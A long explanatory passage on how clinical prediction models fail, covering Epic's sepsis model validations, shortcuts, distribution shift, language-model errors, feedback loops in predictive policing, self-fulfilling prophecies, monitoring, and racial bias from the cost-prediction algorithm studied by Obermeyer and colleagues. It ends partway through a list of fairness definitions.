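Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The records covered 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity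 of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's objections that the hospital had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do first. The objection to the threshold is fair for false alarms, but a higher threshold could only have increased the number of missed cases, and the AUROC does not depend on any one threshold.

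Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

### Shortcuts

A model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on a cue that merely accompanies the condition. Challen and colleagues repeat a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army system that was trained to find armoured vehicles in photographs. All the pictures with vehicles came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one, so the system learned to recognise the weather instead. It did well on those pictures but no better than chance on a second set.

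The first Epic model may also have used a shortcut. Its inputs included antibiotics, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so these orders predict the diagnosis very well, but a nurse learns nothing from an alarm that only reflects a doctor's suspicion.

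The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of whether a sepsis model was picking up clinicians' suspicions. Researchers compared the model's scores from different periods of the hospital stays of 77,000 adults. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model picked up clinicians' suspicions, but the test can't confirm this because it shows only when the scores became informative, not which inputs made them so. Whatever the cause, the 53% figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants early warning.

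This test works when the analyst has a particular cue in mind and knows when it entered the record. For images, developers can produce a *saliency map*, which marks the areas that contributed most to the prediction. If the map highlights the sky instead of the vehicle, the model is relying on a shortcut.

### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Ninety-five organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first version.

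Three studies from 2026 tested the new version. In the table, the AUROC covers whole hospital visits, and the positive predictive value is for a threshold that detects about 60% of sepsis cases. The 2021 study is the exception, with a sensitivity of 33% and a different definition of sepsis.

| Study | Version | Visits | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
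| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2, tuned | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | 2, tuned | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2026 | 2, not tuned | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The second and third rows give the best comparison because both versions scored the same patients in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. It kept most of its advantage, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. It therefore seems to depend much less on the doctors' suspicions than the old version did.

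The Mass General Brigham figures come from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), in which the model ran silently, so no clinician saw its scores. The paper's result on shortcuts is more mixed. For the definition the model was trained on, the AUROC held up before blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate order. That drop may simply reflect a different mix of patients left in the analysis, since a measure of precision rose at the same time.

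Dutta and colleagues also tested the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. Of the 198,494 visits, 5,832 counted as sepsis under one definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. When a condition has several standard definitions, whether an alarm was wrong can depend on which one the auditor uses.

The model's calibration was poor. Its scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no threshold brought the positive predictive value above 50%. The expected calibration error was 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the definition, which is large given that sepsis occurred in less than 3% of visits. A hospital that wants to act at a 5% risk therefore can't set the threshold at 5. It has to use its own records to find the score that corresponds to that risk. That score varies, and across the four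 health systems, the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

All these figures for whole visits make the alarm look more accurate than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from Tufts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and analysts usually keep only the highest one per patient. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which discards any earlier false alarms. For patients without sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay. When they repeated the analysis hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per correct one rose from 6 to 24. Tuning the model to the hospital might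 have improved both results, but the tuned model in the four-system study also needed 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 study because an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. At Tufts, however, a simulated eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms triggered the mute, which then silenced later alerts that would have come just before the onset of sepsis.

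### Inputs unlike any in training

A model calculates a score for any input in the right format, including inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. Take a toy version of the ward model that uses only temperature in degrees Celsius, T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(−4 + (T − 37)))

This gives a patient at 37° a risk of about 2% and a patient at 39° a risk of about 12%. If a thermometer reports the first patient's normal temperature in Fahrenheit, as 98.6, the term in the inner brackets becomes 61.6 instead of 0, and the model calculates a risk of almost 100%. The score becomes more certain as the input moves away from the temperatures the model was fitted to.

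The software can catch this error by rejecting temperatures that no living patient could have. Unfamiliar inputs that look ordinary are harder to catch. Challen and colleagues cite an eye-disease model that worked well on scans from one make of machine but not another, so its developers had to convert the scans to a common form first. They also expect a skin-cancer model trained on lesions that doctors had thought worth a biopsy to do worse in the general population, where most lesions look different, even though no single photograph would be out of range. Developers can measure how far a new input lies from the training examples, but they have to decide which differences matter, and a person may not see any difference in a scan from another machine. If unfamiliar cases keep arriving, the predictions as a whole become skewed.

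### False text from language models

Clinicians now also consult large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word. A false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, so errors are hard to detect from the wording. Developers call content that a model invents a *hallucination*, and many evaluations count how often it occurs.

The number of hallucinations is a poor guide to danger. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examines a tool that 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya used between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found hallucinations in 50, or 3.4%, mostly wrongly expanded acronyms or drug names. The tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of records, yet the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a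 critique of such tools, reports that 46% of the harmful recommendations were for unsuitable medication and 32% left out an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians kept 67 of the harmful recommendations in their final notes, though follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result. In 118 cases, using the tool fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes.

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object to hallucination rates for a related reason. A rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, even though a clinician would act on them very differently. They tested five models on 100 orthodontic questions. To detect false text, 45 of the questions ask about something that does not exist, so any substantive elaboration in reply to these must be unsupported.

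A text can also be wrong because it leaves something out, and checking its individual statements will not reveal that. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) introduces a test that covers both problems. The test uses 100 real cases in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, and lists 4,249 actions the doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. A panel of 29 physicians rated how far each action's benefit outweighed its harm. A model makes an error of *commission* if it recommends an inappropriate action and an error of *omission* if it leaves out an appropriate one, much as the ward alarm can sound falsely or fail to sound.

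In a later revision, Wu and colleagues report tests from May and June 2026 of 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could have caused severe harm. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

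*IatroBench* (2026), a test of six language models, also found more harm from omission than from commission. This evidence is weaker because another language model graded the answers, and one of the six results was not statistically significant under the analysis planned in advance.

### Small changes that should not matter

A prediction may change with small details, such as which of two nurses describes the patient or whether the pulse is 99 or 100 when measured. When this happens, either at least one of the two predictions is wrong or the patient is so close to the threshold that either is acceptable. The model's design affects how often this happens. In a model built from decision trees, the score changes only when a reading crosses one of the trees' cut-off points, so a difference of one heartbeat per minute can move a patient from a low score to a high one.

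Developers can test whether a prediction changes when it shouldn't, even without knowing the right answer, by editing irrelevant details and comparing the outputs. Wu and colleagues, who knew the right answers for their 100 cases, had physicians write 1,000 variants that changed details but not the correct advice. Every model did worse on the variants, although the clinical tools' performance fell less than that of the general language models. A benchmark with one tidy version of each case would therefore make these systems look safer than they are. The physicians were not trying to deceive the models, and an attacker who searches for the most damaging small change can do much more harm than chance variation does.

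### Declining to answer

A model can *abstain* instead of making a prediction. On the ward, it would show "no prediction, please check the patient". Challen and colleagues recommend this when the model's confidence is low, too much information is missing, or the input is unlike the training data.

Whether abstaining is the best choice depends on the loss assigned to each outcome. Suppose a false alarm still has a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 19, and abstaining leads to a quick bedside check that has a loss of 0.8 and always settles the question. Abstaining then has a lower expected loss than sounding the alarm if 0.8 < 1 − p, and a lower expected loss than staying silent if 0.8 < 19 × p. Both conditions hold when p is between about 4% and 20%. If the check had a loss of 0.95 or more, abstaining would never be the best choice, because the better of the other two options never has an expected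 loss above 0.95.

The rule depends only on p. The healthy patient with the Fahrenheit reading has a score of almost 100%, far outside the range for abstaining, so the alarm sounds. The stable patients in the "over 50%" bin of the calibration table, with an average score of 80%, do not trigger abstention either. Abstention based on the model's own confidence handles only the cases that the model scores as doubtful, so confident errors get through. A separate check for unfamiliar inputs can stop some of these errors if it recognises the inputs as unfamiliar. Language models have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues write that these models cannot reliably signal uncertainty or the limits of their knowledge.

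Abstaining can also make a model look better than it is. Epic's second version gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. The four-system study by Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At the University of Michigan the figure was 30%, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

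## Skewed predictions

"Skew" has several meanings in machine learning. Statisticians call a distribution skewed when it is lopsided, like lengths of hospital stay, most of which are short and a few very long. Developers call classes skewed when one outcome is much rarer than the other, as deterioration is on the ward. Engineers use "training-serving skew" when a model's live data are processed differently from its training data. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues, 2023) uses that last term more broadly, for any mismatch between the two sets of data, including a different share of sick patients. Here, as earlier, skewed predictions are those that shift as a whole because of changed data or conditions or the system's own decisions.

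A common way of handling rare outcomes can cause skew, although rarity itself is not skew in this sense. As Challen and colleagues explain, models learn best from roughly equal numbers of cases and non-cases, so developers often rebalance the training data. Without a later correction, the model over-diagnoses the rare condition. On the ward, the odds of deterioration are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. If developers train the model on equal numbers of deteriorations and uneventful days, its predicted odds will be 49 times too high, and a patient with a real risk of 2% will get a score of 50%. Dividing the predicted odds by 49 corrects the error.

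### Live data that go through different processing

American laboratories usually report creatinine, a waste product that shows how well the kidneys work, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Many other countries use micromoles per litre (µmol/L). A healthy result of 1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L. If the ward's laboratory switches to micromoles without telling the model's developers, every patient with a new result will seem to have failing kidneys. A range check would catch this error, as it would catch the Fahrenheit temperatures, but it would miss a new test method that reads 10% higher.

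The timing of inputs can also differ between archived records and live use. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 6:00, the model calculates its score at 7:00 and the result arrives at 9:00. The hospital's archive may file the result under 6:00. A model trained on the archive would then use a blood result at 7:00 that is not available at that time in live use, and a test on archived records will overstate its accuracy. Developers can find both kinds of mismatch before patients' outcomes are known by storing the inputs that the live model received and comparing them with the archived inputs for the same patients.

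### Changes in the patients, the base rate or the disease

Even with identical processing, the cases themselves can change. Let x stand for a patient's readings and y for the outcome. The probability of a particular combination of the two can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome given the readings, which the model tries to estimate. Researchers distinguish three changes:

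- *Covariate shift:* P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The ward admits more elderly patients, but the same readings still carry the same risk.
- *Label shift:* P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. More patients deteriorate, but those who do have the same kinds of readings as before.
- *Concept drift:* P(y | x) changes, so the same readings carry a different risk.

*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) gives the example of a model, trained before vaccines existed to predict death from COVID-19, that would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated. This is concept drift if the model has no information about vaccination. These categories overlap, because label shift also changes P(y | x), and authors use the terms differently. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses "data shift"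 for any change in the joint distribution between training and use, and "data drift" for gradual change over time.

Label shift is the easiest to calculate because it leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. With the ward alarm's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, 10,000 patient-days give these results:

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Missed deteriorations | Positive predictive value |
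|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 480 | 940 | 120 | 34% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 40 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 995 | 10 | 4% |

When the base rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, three-quarters of the correct alarms disappear, but the total number of alarms falls only from 1,140 to 1,035, so a manager who counts alarms would hardly notice the change.

A change in the base rate also makes the scores wrong. If they were well calibrated at a base rate of 2%, a patient with a score of 5% has a real risk of about 1.3% when the base rate is 0.5%, and about 14% when it is 6%. To correct the scores, the hospital multiplies each patient's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones, so it only needs the new base rate. Concept drift is harder to repair because developers need new outcomes to learn what the readings now mean.

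The bottom row of the table resembles a real case. Challen and colleagues cite research in which models that predict acute kidney injury produced more false positives over the years as the condition became less common.

Sensitivity and specificity often change as well when a model is used in a new place. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The first version of Epic's model had a sensitivity of 14.7% there, compared with 33% among University of Michigan inpatients. Some of that gap comes from stricter counting, because the emergency-department study counted only alerts within a six-hour window, although an alert appeared at some point in 41% of the visits with sepsis. In radiology, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 algorithms, of which 81%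 performed worse on data from elsewhere and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. The National Academies attribute such losses to differences in patients, hospital protocols and equipment.

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In early 2020 the mix of patients in American hospitals changed within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the alerts that Epic's sepsis model generated before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients a day, of whom 953 (9%) triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634 a day, but the number who triggered an alert had risen by 43% to 1,363 (21%). The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, after nurses said they were getting too many.

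The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain part of the increase. If only patients who would not normally have triggered an alert had stayed away, 953 of 6,634 patients, or 14%, would have triggered one. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or ill in a different way.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures do not show that the extra alerts were wrong. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 during the first wave needed intensive care or died, and a nurse might well want an alert for those patients. But many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could have prompted unsuitable treatment.

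### Calibration can fail before ranking does

Models also get worse without a sudden change like the pandemic. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, much like the ward alarm. System B predicts sepsis, system C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and system D uses scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days.

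Kopanitsa measured calibration by its *slope*, which comes from fitting a line to the scores and outcomes:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the score

The slope b is 1 if the scores are spread correctly. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. If b is 0.71 and a is 0, for example, patients with a score of 90% have a real risk of 83%, and those with a score of 2% have a real risk of 6%. The table gives each measure before introduction, in the first six months and after that.

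| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: outcome from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first six months, systems A and B each lost only 0.01 in AUROC, well within the margin of error, but their calibration slopes clearly fell. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have thought both systems were fine. System D fits this pattern less well, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 over the same period while its calibration slope remained statistically compatible with 1. The two measures have different scales, so a fall of 0.13 in calibration slope is not thirteen times as serious as a fall of 0.01 in AUROC.

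Pure label shift would produce good ranking with poor calibration, because the AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among patients who deteriorate and among those who do not, and label shift changes neither distribution. But it is an unlikely explanation for system A, where the base rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Falling calibration was most strongly associated with missing inputs in systems A, B and C, and with changes in which inputs were available in system D. It had little association with changes in patients' demographics in any of the four. In systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. These associations do not prove that missing data caused the decline, and four models in one organisation are a small sample.

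When a model is moved to another hospital, its ranking can also degrade less than its calibration. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a thyroid-cancer model that kept an AUROC of almost 0.90 at a new site while its calibration slope fell to 0.30. For every 100 events the model predicted there, 61 happened.

### Outcomes known only for selected cases

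All these measurements require outcomes, and some systems determine whose outcomes can be known. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives hiring and parole as examples. An employer can observe the job performance of only the people it hires, and a parole board can observe reoffending only among the prisoners it releases. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

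Suppose a welfare agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 300 are fraudulent. Its model flags 1,000 claims, and investigators check them and find 200 frauds. The other 100 are among the 9,000 claims that nobody checked. The agency can calculate the positive predictive value, which is 20%, but not the sensitivity. If it assumes that unchecked claims are honest, it will conclude that the model caught every fraud, when it actually caught 67%. A new model trained on those records will learn that claims like the 100 missed frauds are honest.

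The agency can estimate how many frauds it is missing by checking some unflagged claims at random. If it checks 450 of the 9,000, it can expect to find about five frauds, which implies about 100 among all 9,000. But it could easily find two or nine by chance, so a reliable estimate would take many more checks, most of them on honest people.

When an official rather than a model chooses the cases, the recorded outcomes can be misleading in another way. A parole board may release one of two prisoners with identical files because he made a good impression at the hearing. If such impressions help predict reoffending, the released prisoners are less likely to reoffend than those who stayed in prison, and a model that uses only the files will underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

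Hospital data also include only selected cases. The emergency-department study of Epic's model counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a blood culture and an antibiotic, so sepsis that both the doctors and the model missed would not count as a miss. In other systems, the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for what matters, which is a source of bias.

### Patrols that produce their own data

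A police force finds more crime where it sends more officers. If software uses those findings to plan the next patrols, a small difference between districts can grow. Suppose that a city makes 1,000 patrols a week, and that a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. In the first week the city divides the patrols equally. After that, software divides them in proportion to the crimes discovered the week before. On average, this happens:

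| Week | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 21 | 129 | 871 | 13 | 96 |
| 31 | 54 | 946 | 5 | 104 |

In week 2 the patrols match the real difference in crime. But district B then has more patrols as well as slightly more crime, and the software counts both as crime. By week 31, district B gets 95% of the patrols, although the crime rates have not changed.

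Ensign and colleagues analyse a version with a longer memory. An urn contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, the urn gets another ball of the same colour. The researchers prove that if the discovery rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of black balls eventually approaches 100%. With equal rates, the urn settles on a share that depends on its starting contents and chance. If it begins with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so the software may keep favouring one district even though the two are alike.

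This can take a very long time. If there are ten balls of each colour at the start and chance is ignored, district B's share reaches two-thirds only after about 30,000 discovered crimes. The effect is much faster when the rates differ more or the software discards old data, as it does in the table.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated patrols in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, using past police records and estimates of drug use from health surveys. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the busier area, but under an urn model that removed a few old balls each day, all of them eventually went there. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime, like an earthquake, temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not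 settle at the right level. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Their remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If officers go to one district 90% of the time, the software discards 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other district. Dividing the crimes by the number of patrols works for the same reason. In week 21 of the table, 13/129 and 96/871 recover the original rates of 10% and 11%. With this correction, the simulated allocations moved to about the right level.

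The simulations are evidence of a mechanism, not of what happened in any city. They assume that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting varies by area and type of crime, in which case the remedy might fail.

### Predictions that change the patient's outcome

A clinical prediction can also change the outcome used to check it. Challen and colleagues describe a system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, who then get palliative care instead of treatment meant to cure them. The patients die sooner, and if the system keeps learning from such outcomes, it predicts a poor prognosis for similar patients with more confidence.

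van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that such a model can do harm and still look accurate. In their main example, a cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps.

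Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. With these invented numbers, radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours:

| Alive after six months | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

In this hypothetical example, twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. Doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

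A calibration check would detect the change, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it for treatment decisions, it has been useless for those decisions. Each group's outcomes still match the old predictions, so the new treatment policy cannot have changed those outcomes.

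Conversely, a model can score worse because it helps patients. If the ward alarm leads nurses to prevent deteriorations, patients with high scores will stay well, and the alarm's AUROC and calibration will both get worse. Whether a fall in AUROC is a good sign depends on whom the hospital treated before. If it treated nobody and now treats high-risk patients, the fall means that treatment helped them. But if it treated everybody and has stopped treating low-risk patients, the fall means that those patients needed the treatment. These rules come from a simplified setting with two groups of patients and an earlier policy that was the same for everyone, so a real hospital could not apply them mechanically.

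Retraining a model on outcomes that its own alarms have changed can stop it from flagging patients who need care. Suppose that patients with a certain pattern of readings have a 40% risk of deterioration, and that prompt care after an alarm prevents nine in ten of those deteriorations. In the new records, the risk for this pattern is 4%. A model trained on them gives such patients a score of 4%, which is below the ward's 5% threshold for an alarm. They no longer receive prompt care, and their risk returns to 40%. To avoid this, developers have to record who received an alarm and what treatment followed, and estimate what would have happened without that treatment.

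### What monitoring detects and what it misses

The direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with outcomes, but outcomes arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, the delay was one to three days for intensive-care transfers, up to two weeks for sepsis, and two to eight weeks for the diagnoses in system C. A fault in system C could therefore affect patients for nearly two months before the first reliable figures were available. For scans, someone may also have to label a fresh sample by hand every few months.

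Hospitals can check inputs immediately. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) reviews methods that include cumulative sum charts, which factories have long used to detect small, lasting changes. For example, a ward might normally be missing 5% of its laboratory values. Each day, the chart subtracts 6% from the missing share and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. It gives a warning when the total reaches 10 percentage points. If the share rises to 8% and stays there, the total grows from zero by 2 points a day and triggers a warning on the fifth day. A single day at 10% adds only 4 points, which is too few to trigger a warning.

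A more general test compares the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones. Subasri and colleagues tried this on the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, with a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The test detected differences between academic and community hospitals, and a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After that change, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The test found no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive version of a third blood test, or when the researchers treated the pandemic as a single period. Averaging over a long period can hide a brief shift, and the test did detect one in April 2020 when they examined the data in 14-day windows.

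Subasri and colleagues also used the test to trigger retraining, and report that during the pandemic this raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with a model that was not retrained. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, that model must have scored 0.56 or less, at best slightly better than chance. A gain this large needs confirmation elsewhere, especially because the study was a simulation on past records and no clinician acted on the predictions.

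Tests that don't use outcomes can miss concept drift. If a new drug halves the risk associated with certain readings, the readings and scores may not change. The tests can also react to harmless changes, such as a new group of patients for whom the model works well. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024), a simulation using the better-quality images from a collection of 186,266 retinal photographs, concludes that such tests are good enough to be part of the routine monitoring for which manufacturers are responsible under EU law. The researchers still recommend trying the tests on real shifts affecting a deployed product.

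Monitoring accuracy cannot show whether a model that changes treatment helps patients. At the cancer centre, the AUROC improved while more patients died, and with a successful ward alarm it would get worse while more patients stayed well. A hospital has to compare the health of patients treated with the model's help to the health of similar patients treated without it, preferably in a randomised trial.

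## Biased predictions

Figures for a whole ward can hide errors that fall mostly on some of its patients. The word "bias" does not always refer to this problem. In statistics, the bias of an estimate is its average error:

bias = average of (estimate − true value)

A thermometer that reads half a degree too high for everyone is biased in this sense, although no group fares worse than another. A model can also be biased in this sense when its average error is zero. Suppose the ward has equal numbers of men and women, and its model gives both groups an average risk of 10%, but 6% of the men and 14% of the women deteriorate. The model overestimates the risk for men and underestimates it for women, and the two errors cancel in the average. An analyst can find this bias only with records of who belongs to which group.

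### Too few examples and weaker measurements

Training reduces the total error over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a blood marker signals heart disease above 20 units in men and above 12 in women. Developers train a model with a single cut-off on 9,500 men and 500 women, and one in five patients of each sex has a value between 12 and 20. A cut-off of 20 misclassifies 100 women and no men, while a cut-off of 12 misclassifies 1,900 men and no women. Training will therefore produce a cut-off of 20, which makes the model 99% accurate overall but only 80% accurate for women.

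If the developers add the patient's sex as an input, the model can learn a separate cut-off for each sex. But it still has only a nineteenth as many examples of women as of men, which typically makes the margin of error for the women's cut-off more than four times as wide. Ueda and colleagues call this problem minority bias. They cite heart-risk models that were trained mainly on men and assess women inaccurately.

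More training examples help less when the measurement is less informative for one group. For example, melanoma is harder to identify in images of dark skin than of light skin. Data may also be missing more often for some patients. Ueda and colleagues give the example of patients in isolation, who may have fewer recorded vital signs, leaving an alarm with less information to detect that they are getting worse. In these cases the hospital has to improve the images or take readings more often.

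### A target that stands in for something else

A model can be biased even when its data are plentiful and accurate. It learns to predict whatever its developers recorded as the answer, and that record may be a poor substitute for what they care about.

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but at that threshold Black patients had an average of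 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The bias came from the algorithm's target, which was the cost of a patient's care. Its predictions of cost were close to unbiased. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including trouble with transport or childcare, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because of the gap, even a perfect prediction of cost would understate how ill Black patients were, and comparing predictions with cost data could not reveal the problem.

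A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because people who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. But laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

In the study's best-known result, Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold and would have made up 46.5% after correction. The second figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which are not known when a model makes its predictions. The researchers also trained their own models. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of scores from a model that predicted cost,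 and 26.7% from one that predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the target thus nearly doubled the share of Black patients but left it well below the simulated share. The second model was modestly worse at predicting cost. Its highest-scoring patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the first.

### Three definitions of fairness

To decide whether a model is biased, an analyst has to choose which figures should be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions, of which three come up most in disputes about risk scores:

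- *Equal error rates:* the model has the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate in every group. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of true negatives that the model flags, or 1 minus specificity. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of true positives that it misses, or 1 minus sensitivity.
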